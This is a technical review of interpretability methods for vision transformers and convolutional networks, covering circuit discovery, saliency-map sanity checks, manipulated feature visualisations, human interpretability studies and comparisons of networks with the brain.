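I(u → d) = Σᵢ ∂/∂uᵢ [ Σⱼ gⱼ dⱼ ] · (uᵢ − uᵢ′), with gⱼ = ∂m/∂dⱼ held constant.

Here i and j stand for patches. Because the inner sum is a single number, one backward pass gives the effects of every earlier feature in every patch. Without the sum, each downstream feature would need a separate pass for every patch. Summing makes the calculation about 200 times faster, reducing it to a few seconds per image.

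The gradients in ViTs are also noisy, so Kim and colleagues use LibraGrad, an existing method that removes or rescales some of the backward paths through attention and normalisation. After this correction, the contributions of the inputs and the constant terms add up to the output. To extend LibraGrad to sparse features, they also block the gradient through the step where the autoencoder rescales its input.

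The method then selects a circuit backwards from the class score. In the last layer, it keeps the k most important features. In each earlier layer, it keeps the k features with the strongest total connection to those already chosen. Earlier methods for language models ranked each feature by its effect through all later features. Suppose one feature has an effect of 1 through the chosen features and 9 through others, while a second has an effect of 4, all through the chosen ones. The earlier methods would rank the first feature higher, while Kim and colleagues' method would rank the second higher.

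### How much of the decision the circuits account for

To measure faithfulness, Kim and colleagues calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

where "empty" means a network with no features left in the circuit. If the full network gives a class score of 12, the empty one 2 and the circuit 11, the faithfulness is 0.9. They tested 1,500 ImageNet photographs with circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, and report the area under the resulting curve as a percentage.

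| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Selected neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, earlier selection rule | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, selected backwards along connections | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Sparse features clearly make better circuits than neurons. In CLIP, the neuron circuits did little better than random ones. But as in the blind comparison, the neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, so they were a weak baseline. Correcting the gradients helped more than changing the selection rule, especially in CLIP.

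The 94.1 per cent figure summarises circuits of all sizes, while the published diagrams show only three features per layer. In the diagram for recognising a Granny Smith apple, the ViT's features for green dominate up to layer 5, a detector for round shapes appears in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths follows in layer 9. The sequence is plausible, but the overall score doesn't show whether three features per layer would be enough to produce the classification.

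### Curve and position circuits

The same method can explain a feature instead of a class if m is the feature's activation. Kim and colleagues used it on a detector for upward arches in the supervised ViT. Colour-contrast features in the first layer fed a line detector in the next, which fed a simpler curve detector. Line and curve detectors together fed the arch detector. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in a similar order. DINOv2 and CLIP also combined lines at different angles into curves.

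This is the most direct evidence so far that a circuit, not just a feature, recurs in a ViT. It is less detailed than the InceptionV1 evidence because the ViT diagram shows only which features contributed, not where each piece of curve had to be. The mechanism may also differ. Kim and colleagues tested the ViT's curve detectors on drawings with a whole curve inside each patch. All the pixels of such a curve are in one vector, so the network may not need to combine lines from neighbouring positions as InceptionV1 does.

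Another circuit leads to a feature that responds to the left side of an object. First-layer detectors for precise positions combine into a broader position detector, which contributes to the final feature. An error term from the third layer also contributes, so part of this circuit is information that the autoencoder could not capture.

### What averaging over patches discards

Kim and colleagues average each feature's activation over the patches because many patches hold similar features. This makes the diagrams small enough to read, but they no longer show how features are arranged in the image. Take four patches in a two-by-two grid:

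```
          image 1        image 2
window    4  4           0  0
          0  0           4  4

wheel     0  0           4  4
          4  4           0  0
```

The window and wheel features each average 2 in both images, but only the first image has the windows above the wheels. The car detector in InceptionV1 depends on this arrangement, which is visible in its grids of weights.

Adding up effects can also hide a connection, as it can with expanded weights. If a feature raises a later one by 3 from patches on the left and lowers it by 3 from patches on the right, the total is zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some interactions between patches may matter, especially those with the class token, and leave them to future work. They also note that the gradients capture attention and the feed-forward layers only indirectly, so a diagram can show that "round" leads to "fruit" without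 showing which attention head, if any, carried the information.

### Vi-CD: connections between heads and feed-forward blocks

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, trace connections between the components that Kim and colleagues' diagrams leave out. Their method, Vi-CD, treats each attention head and feed-forward block as a node. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can change what one component receives from another without changing anything else. Under patching, component v receives

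Σᵤ [ iᵤ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤ) rᵤ(x̃) ],

where rᵤ(x) is the output of an earlier component u for the original image, rᵤ(x̃) is its output for an altered image, and iᵤ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't.

A ViT-Base would have about 11,600 possible connections if every head received its inputs separately. Żukowska and colleagues give all the heads in a block one shared input node, which reduces the number to about 2,000. The heads still send their outputs separately, but the circuit can't show that a signal matters to only one head in a block.

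To make the altered image, they remove the object and use an image generator to fill the gap with plausible background. They then test one connection at a time by replacing its signal with the signal from the altered image. If the target class score hardly changes, they permanently remove the connection before testing the next. They use 128 photographs for each class, all of which the original network classifies correctly.

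On the ViT-Base, the resulting circuits kept nearly all the model's accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of its connections. Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with two language-model methods they had adapted to ViTs. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient, did little better than removing connections at random. EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, did better but needed about ten times as many connections as Vi-CD to reach similar accuracy. Vi-CD also did best on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

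The accuracy figures come only from photographs of the target class, so a zebra circuit that classified every image as "zebra" would score 100 per cent. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this problem by merging the circuits for two classes, and report that the merged circuits could distinguish the two classes without further training.

The altered images also keep their backgrounds. Patching a connection therefore hardly changes any background signals it carries, so the method tends to leave background connections out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they want to find how the network recognises the object. But background information still reaches the classifier through the patched connections. Ghiasi and colleagues found that a ViT can often classify a photograph from its background, so a Vi-CD circuit may describe only part of the decision.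 Background alone can't explain the results, however, because random circuits of the same size did much worse.

### Different runs find different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class with different photographs. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number found in at least one of the circuits. Two circuits of 200 connections that share 160, for example, score 160 / 240 = 0.67. Scores were typically between 0.6 and 0.8. About a third of the connections appeared in at least 90 per cent of runs. Connections from attention heads were the least stable, and using more photographs made the circuits more consistent.

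The researchers suggest that the network has several overlapping ways to do the same thing, so a search gives one plausible circuit among many. The order of pruning could also affect which circuit the search gives, because if two connections carry the same information, removing either one may make the other necessary. In both cases, a connection's absence from a circuit is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

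A different kind of test supports the connections that Vi-CD does find. Words written on a photograph can make OpenCLIP name the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for this effect and weakened the signals passing through them. With large text, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. The small loss of accuracy is more informative than the drop in attacks, because they had chosen how much to weaken the signals so that attacks would fall by about 90 per cent. Weakening random connections reduced the attacks much less.

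### Methods borrowed from language models

Researchers have mostly adapted circuit methods for image transformers from work on text transformers rather than convolutional networks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote that most research in the field had covered convolutional image networks and two families of text models, and called it an open question how well methods carry over to other architectures.

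Joseph and Nanda introduced Prisma, a library for vision transformers based on one for language models, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. Using a photograph of a cat and a dog, they patched the class token's part of a single attention head and changed the network's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". This shows that activation patching works on a vision transformer, but a result from one photograph doesn't establish that the head always has this role.

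The table lists the main differences that these researchers and the two circuit studies describe.

| Language model | Vision transformer | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences have few tokens | An image has dozens or hundreds of patches | Average over patches, or treat a whole head as one node |
| Changing one word can remove the key information | An object covers many patches | Remove the object and fill in the background |
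| Gradients are relatively stable | Gradients are noisy | Correct them, or test each connection directly |
| Many models pass information only from earlier to later tokens | Any patch can affect any other | None that restores a fixed direction |
| A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens helps to name what a vector holds | There is no standard list of visual concepts | Use ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or label features by hand |
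| Tasks such as matching a verb to its subject are easy to define | Images of one class may need different computations | Study one image, or many images of one class |

Some ideas from language models have no clear counterpart in image models. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, but image patches don't follow one another in the way that tokens in a text do.

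The language-model methods did not work unchanged on ViTs, even though the two kinds of model share an architecture. EAP did little better than chance on ViTs, and Kim and colleagues' circuits were far less faithful without corrected gradients. Żukowska and colleagues did not test EAP with such a correction, so Vi-CD's lead over faster methods may be smaller than their comparison suggests.

Kim and colleagues also tried Cross-Layer Attribution, a circuit method designed for convolutional networks that Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues published in 2024. It chooses units by their effect on later layers instead of on the class score. On the sparse features of the three ViTs, its faithfulness was 56.3 per cent for the supervised ViT, 41.3 for DINOv2 and 36.7 for CLIP. This was better than random circuits but worse than even the uncorrected version of Kim and colleagues' own method. It did as well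 as the final version of their method, or slightly better, at finding features that affect later ones. Kim and colleagues had to rewrite Cross-Layer Attribution from its published description, and they did not run it on a convolutional network for comparison. Its low faithfulness may therefore come from ignoring the class score, as they suggest, rather than from the change of architecture.

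## Do the tools give true and useful answers?

Researchers who think the visual tools were never reliable can point to failures even on convolutional networks. Some well-known heatmaps barely change when someone replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. Researchers have also built convolutional networks in which a unit's synthetic image has nothing to do with how that unit responds to photographs. In the largest experiment with people, photographs helped more than synthetic images on every network where the researchers compared the two, and networks of different designs had similar scores.

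### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and checking whether its heatmaps for a photograph changed. They started with the weights nearest the output and worked block by block towards the input, making a new heatmap at each step, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for the convolutional network Inception v3. They also ran a version in which they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

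They compared heatmaps mainly by the rank correlation between their pixels.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | The map stayed almost the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the two methods above) | The map stayed almost the same |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signs became random |

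The methods in the last row multiply each pixel's gradient by its value, at least approximately. In a picture of a white digit on black, the black pixels have a value of 0, so the product is 0 whatever the gradient. The map therefore shows the digit even if the network is random. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but much of the similarity remained when they took absolute values. Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark takes absolute values, so it can miss this difference.

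Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the data, shuffling the labels of the training images and training networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. The guided backpropagation map changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, so a person could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

### Why an untrained network can outline an object

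Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any trained model. The two looked strikingly alike. A small example shows how an untrained convolutional network can produce such a map. Suppose a network has one random filter, (2, −1). At each position it doubles a pixel, subtracts the pixel to the right and replaces a negative result with zero. Its output is the sum of the results. For a row that continues at the same brightness on both sides, the gradients are:

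```
pixels      1   1   1   3   3   3
gradient    1   1  -1   2   1   1
```

In an even area, brightening a pixel slightly raises one unit by twice the increase and lowers another by the increase itself, so the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1. At the edge, one unit computes 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so it outputs zero and passes on no gradient. This changes the heatmap values for the two pixels it reads, so the heatmap marks the edge even though nobody trained the filter.

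In this tiny network even the plain gradient traces the edge, although it passed the test on deeper networks. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that convolution itself causes the edge detection. If so, the problem might be milder in a ViT. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, a variant of the vision transformer, and found that its saliency maps changed a great deal. The result covers one unusual design and one kind of map, so it doesn't show that Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation would pass on a standard ViT.

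### A dispute over the test

Guided backpropagation may have failed the test because of the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A trained network and a random one could both reasonably produce a map of the digit, so matching maps would not show whether the method works. They argue that ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, could cause the same problem.

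In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both which images the researcher uses and what the trained network learns. They propose measuring the effect of training on the map for an image x across several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] · P(t | x),

where S is the heatmap, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. If only ordinary tasks count, this reduces to the original test.

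Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should produce different maps. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether anything was missing. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, each from a different group of five classes, and trained a network to identify only the class from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures when applied to a random ResNet18, but only the espresso when applied to the trained one.

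Guided backpropagation is therefore somewhat sensitive to training. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence consists of example heatmaps. Someone looking at a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether the network has learned anything.

### Building a network whose visualisations mislead

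Feature visualisation had no comparable test until 2023, when Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues published *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a few units to InceptionV1 to test whether they could change a unit's synthetic image without changing how the unit responds to photographs.

Suppose the network already has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimisation. They then combined the three:

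B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F + kE − k), A = B + C,

where k is a large constant. If D is 3, F is 8 and k is 100, the results are:

```
                   E   B   C   A
photograph         1   0   8   8
synthetic image    0   3   0   3
```

Unit A copies the feather unit when the network processes a photograph and the doughnut unit during optimisation. Visualising A therefore produces a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. The classifier that tells photographs from optimisation images was right 99.49 per cent of the time, because optimisation starts from noise and never produces anything close to a photograph.

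The researchers used this circuit to swap the visualisations of all the units in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa by replacing the doughnut unit with a filter that contained a fixed picture.

Geirhos and colleagues' other construction needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so they added filters to a ResNet-50 layer that respond only to activations above the range photographs produce. The filters were inactive on photographs, so the network's accuracy didn't change, but they dominated the optimisation that generates the synthetic images. The resulting images for all 512 units in the layer were nearly identical.

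A company could in principle use such a trick to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible and present the circuits mainly as a proof of concept. The circuit with the classifier only combines the outputs of existing units. It doesn't depend on convolution, so it should work on a ViT too.

### Are ordinary networks affected?

Nobody has tampered with most networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar mismatch in the original InceptionV1. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes, made ten synthetic images for each, and measured, in every layer, the rank correlation between the activations for the synthetic images and those for photographs.

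They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if the same-class correlation is 0.30 and the different-class correlation is 0.10, a synthetic image with a correlation of 0.12 scores (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

The scores were close to zero through the first two thirds of the network, which means that the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for photographs of pizzas as to those for photographs of cats. The scores rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how neural networks process natural images.

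That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which tested class units in one convolutional network. The method's developers had already found its images hard to read near the output. The curve detectors are much earlier in the network, and the evidence for them also includes photographs, drawings and weights. Unusual colours or textures might also explain low scores in the earliest layers. But the mismatch continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects, where a good image of a cat should resemble a photograph of one.

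This check is harder to use with newer methods. VITAL, for example, adjusts an image until the activations it produces resemble those from photographs, so it would probably score well by design. Geirhos and colleagues treat the check as a minimum requirement, because a method that passes may still mislead.

### What the strongest image can't determine

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what activation maximisation can guarantee. Suppose someone knows only which images excite a unit most and least, and how strongly it responds to each. To keep the example small, let the image be one pixel with a brightness between 0 and 1:

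```
brightness   0    0.25   0.5   0.75   1
unit 1       0    0      0     0.5    1
unit 2       0    0.5    1     1      1
```

Both units have their lowest activation for a black pixel and their highest for a white one, so the same two images describe both equally well. But at half brightness, unit 1's activation is 0 and unit 2's is 1, so any prediction based on the images will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always guessing 0.5, without looking at the images, would never be off by more than 0.5.

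The general proof constructs such a pair for any given highest and lowest points. A large enough neural network can compute either function, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help. Knowing that the response never falls as the brightness rises doesn't help either, since this is true of both units in the example. The images are certain to be sufficient only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input. Geirhos and colleagues say the argument extends to the photographs that activate a unit most.

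This result concerns the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues say it is still an open problem how often training produces units whose extreme responses misrepresent the rest of their behaviour. They found a weak hint in data from 84 units of InceptionV1. People understood a unit better if the gradient changed direction less over the first steps of optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the size of the turns and people's scores). A broader measure of the optimisation path's straightness was unrelated to people's scores.

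### What people can predict from the images

Experiments with people can show whether these worst cases are common. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues showed participants the images that most and least excited a unit in GoogLeNet. The participants chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit strongly. Geirhos and colleagues report that synthetic images helped people do better than chance, but real photographs helped them more.

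This doesn't contradict the proof, which allows people to be right about many particular units. The task was also easier than the one in the proof, since one of the two photographs excited the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly. It also measures a narrow kind of usefulness, because predicting a unit's response is very different from finding a model's mistakes.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task to compare nine networks. Six had different designs: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. Two were versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained with the CLIP method on 400 million captioned images. The last was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to mislead a network. They chose 84 units from each network by repeatedly picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. For the ViTs, they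 used only feed-forward layers.

In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated the unit, and the other showed nine that activated it least. The two new photographs appeared between them, and random guessing would be right half the time. Each participant completed 40 such trials, plus practice trials and five obvious ones to check that they were paying attention. For each network and kind of image, 63 people passed the quality checks, so 30 different people judged each unit. The published dataset covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the checks.

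### Nine networks with similar scores

With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, whichever network the unit came from. They did no better with units from any of the newer networks than with units from GoogLeNet, and they did worse with those from ConvNeXt and ViT. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect gaps of about ten percentage points, the size they considered important in practice, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

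This is weak evidence that the move away from convolution made units harder to understand, because ConvNeXt, which is convolutional throughout, also scored below GoogLeNet. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent across the nine networks, but had no clear relation to people's scores with photographs.

Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs on all seven convolutional networks. They were more helpful on the ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes than on any other network except GoogLeNet, possibly because there is less noise for optimisation to exploit in such a network. People also judged poorly what they had learned from synthetic images. With photographs, confident answers were correct more often than less confident ones on almost every network, but with synthetic images they were on at most two.

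In most networks, a layer's position made little difference to how easy it was to understand. But in the two CLIP-style networks, later layers were clearly easier to understand than early ones. This trend was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet, so the amount or kind of training data may matter more here than the architecture.

### Harder trials

The score of 80 per cent comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for ResNet-50 and its CLIP-style version with the same examples but less extreme new photographs, taken from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations.

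Even moving to the 99th percentile reduced scores sharply. People did little better than guessing with synthetic images. Their scores with photographs kept falling as the task became harder, and the units they had understood best in the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

The harder task might have been unfair if a unit responded to one thing at extreme activations and to something else at moderate ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. They take this as a sign that the unit behaves similarly across the range, although a smooth distribution could still contain a mixture of features. Either way, the examples told people little about moderate responses, which are far more common than extreme ones. The researchers didn't run the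 harder trials on a ViT, so it is unknown whether scores fall faster on that architecture.

### Why the ViTs had no synthetic images

The study compares synthetic images with photographs only on convolutional networks, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose not to use Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe for synthesising images for ViTs. They think the recipe's strong noise turns gradient-guided optimisation into a random search for images that happen to activate the unit. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible.

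The objection is reasonable in a study that compares networks, because if the ViT images came from a different kind of search, a difference in people's scores might reflect the search rather than the units. But it doesn't show that the ViT images were wrong, since an image that strongly activates a unit is evidence about that unit however someone found it.

The later prediction studies of MACO and VITAL don't fill this gap, because neither tested synthetic images of a ViT's inner units.

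### Scoring units without people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data partly so that others could develop an automatic score.

In 2024, Zimmermann, David Klindt and Wieland Brendel published a score that, according to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), replaces people's choices with a measure of how alike two images look. It assumes that a person would probably choose a new photograph that resembles the strongly activating examples. The score correlates with the human results. When the researchers applied it to different networks, most of the difference between the networks appeared to come from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret, which they linked to superposition. A typical unit may therefore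 be about as readable in one network as in another, even if the networks' average scores differ.

An automatic score makes it practical to compare far more networks, but it has the same weaknesses as the task it imitates. It also measures visual resemblance, so it could underrate a unit whose examples look different but share a meaning that people would recognise.

### Did the task favour some networks?

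Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the two-choice task. Participants can sometimes answer by elimination, using the images that activate the unit least to rule out one of the photographs. To measure this, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images should give almost no information about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50 per cent.

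The new baseline scores were 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a ViT. In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and the ViT 80. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines from these scores, the ViT came out ahead, at about 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 had a baseline of 60, so it could gain at most 40 points, and it gained 23, or 58 per cent of them. The ViT had a baseline of 53.6, so it could gain at most 46.4 points, and it gained about 26.4, or 57 per cent. The two are practically equal by this measure, so the control experiment is good evidence that the original ranking was unreliable, but not that ViT units are easier to understand.

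### Six vision transformers compared in 2026

Colin and colleagues designed new tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw a MACO image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps marking where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of each network instead of from single neurons. Unlike the earlier blind ratings of such features, these tasks tested what people had understood.

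To score a click, the researchers used a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked, and p̄ the share with a value below the map's average. For a click on an above-average pixel, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p̄) / (1 − p̄),

and for any other click it is 0.5 p / p̄. If 80 per cent of pixels are below average and the click beats 95 per cent of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.875.

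Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this map would average 0.35, because most would land on below-average pixels. The scale therefore penalizes features confined to a small area.

The study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the click scores multiplied by 100, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, and people's confidence in their descriptions on a five-point scale.

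| Network | Training | Clicks | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

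All six are vision transformers, and five are about the same size, yet their click scores differ by as much as 15 points. Training can therefore greatly affect how well people understand the features of networks with the same basic design. The networks trained on labels may have had an advantage, because the researchers selected features that mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs. The study included no convolutional network for comparison. It also can't show whether the synthetic images helped, because participants saw all three kinds of explanation together.

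People were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest scores for both clicks and agreement. Confidence was also a poor guide to understanding when Zimmermann and colleagues showed people synthetic images. Ratings of how clear an explanation feels are therefore a weak substitute for testing predictions.

Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between people's scores and a network's performance on other tasks. But they had only six networks, so they could have missed a real relation. Even the correlation of −0.77 between accurate segmentation and how well people's descriptions fitted the images wasn't significant.

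Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicks. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found no reliable relation between how concentrated a single unit's activation was and how well people understood that unit. Both results can be right, since one compares network averages and the other compares individual units. The later study also used learned features, which may respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do. If so, a small active area would be a better clue to what they detect.

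## Does distance from biology explain what fails?

Several tools built for convolutional networks fail on some newer designs, which also borrow less from the visual cortex. The lost resemblance may cause the failures, or some other change may cause both. The answer depends partly on what "brain-like" means, because a network can resemble the brain in its design, its internal responses to images or its behaviour, and can score well on one of these but badly on another.

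### Design

Vision transformers drop most of the locality and hierarchy that convolutional networks took from studies of the cortex. But the attention that replaces them may resemble something the brain does. Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, used attention to model how information from different parts of the visual field reaches brain areas that specialise in categories such as faces. Their model predicted people's brain activity while they viewed natural scenes much better than alternatives with fixed receptive fields. This is evidence against the idea that routing information differently for each image is inherently unbiological. It doesn't show that attention inside a ViT works like the cortex, because the model used attention to link a network's features to brain areas.

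Sharkey and colleagues point out that experimenters have also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several kinds of features, in brains. If polysemantic units make a ViT hard to interpret, making it more brain-like would not necessarily help.

### Internal responses

Brain-Score, an online benchmark, measures how well a network's activations predict recordings from a monkey's brain. Researchers show the network and the monkey the same images, fit a linear formula from one layer's activations to the neurons' responses, and test the formula on other images. Much of this work concerns the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects.

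For some years after AlexNet, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted IT responses better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks and found the relationship had reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put the turning point at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. They then split hundreds of networks into two groups by accuracy. In the more accurate group, neither architecture family nor any other design choice they examined explained the differences in how well the networks predicted IT responses.

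Training had a larger effect. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues used maps in which people had marked the parts of a photograph that mattered for recognising the object. They trained six networks to classify images while making their gradient maps resemble the human ones. In simplified form, the training minimised

classification error + λ Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − φᵢ‖,

where gᵢ is the network's gradient map at scale i, φᵢ is the human map at the same scale, and λ sets how much the match counts. The six ranged from VGG16 to MaxViT. On average they predicted IT responses significantly better than the best of the other networks. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the mismatch in architecture matters far less than training. The recordings covered only 28 images and came from areas chosen for their responses to faces, so the size of the effect may not hold for IT as a whole.

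This training also makes a network's heatmaps look more human, but a human-looking heatmap is poor evidence that the tool that produced it works. Linsley and colleagues report that ordinary ViTs often rely on backgrounds and watermarks, and a faithful heatmap has to highlight whatever the network relies on.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided many of the differences between ready-made networks by training over 600 from scratch. They fitted curves to the networks' similarity to the brain and to primate behaviour as computation increased:

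neural similarity = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural similarity = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

Here C is the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations. In the first formula, ten times as much computation removes about 31 per cent of the remaining gap to a limit of 0.48. In the second, it removes only about 13 per cent, but the limit is a perfect score. So a network's behaviour can keep becoming more like that of primates after its internal responses have stopped doing so.

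Gokce and Schrimpf found that, with enough training, all the architectures reached similar scores for resemblance to the brain. ResNets already resembled it fairly well before training, whereas ViTs and ConvNeXt started lower and needed more data. ConvNeXt is convolutional, so convolution alone doesn't explain the ResNets' resemblance before training. The comparison after training is less controlled, because the study used different training recipes for ConvNeXt and the ViTs than for the other networks.

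These scores may also be too coarse to distinguish between architectures. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. CLIP's ResNet-50 and its ViT were both among the best matches. By one measure, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity as well as other people's brain activity did.

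Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. A layer that matches one brain region should also resemble the other regions to the same degree as that region does. Suppose the scores for the first visual area (V1), the second (V2) and a face area are:

```
                       V1    V2    face area
another person's V1    0.5   0.4   0.1
network layer          0.5   0.3   0.4
```

The layer matches V1 as well as another person's V1 does, but it resembles the face area far too much. The correlation between the two rows is only 0.24. Some top-ranked networks also failed this test, and networks with nearly equal ordinary scores differed widely on it. A high Brain-Score therefore doesn't establish that a network processes images as the brain does, whatever its architecture.

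### Behaviour

Shape bias measures whether a network classifies objects by outline or by surface. Researchers make pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and calculate

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Adults score about 0.96. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that the measure excludes all other answers. A network that answered "cat" nine times, "elephant" once and nonsense 990 times would score 0.9.

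Error consistency compares which images two observers get wrong. It is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a network are each right 80 per cent of the time, chance alone gives an agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An observed agreement of 0.84 then gives κ = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

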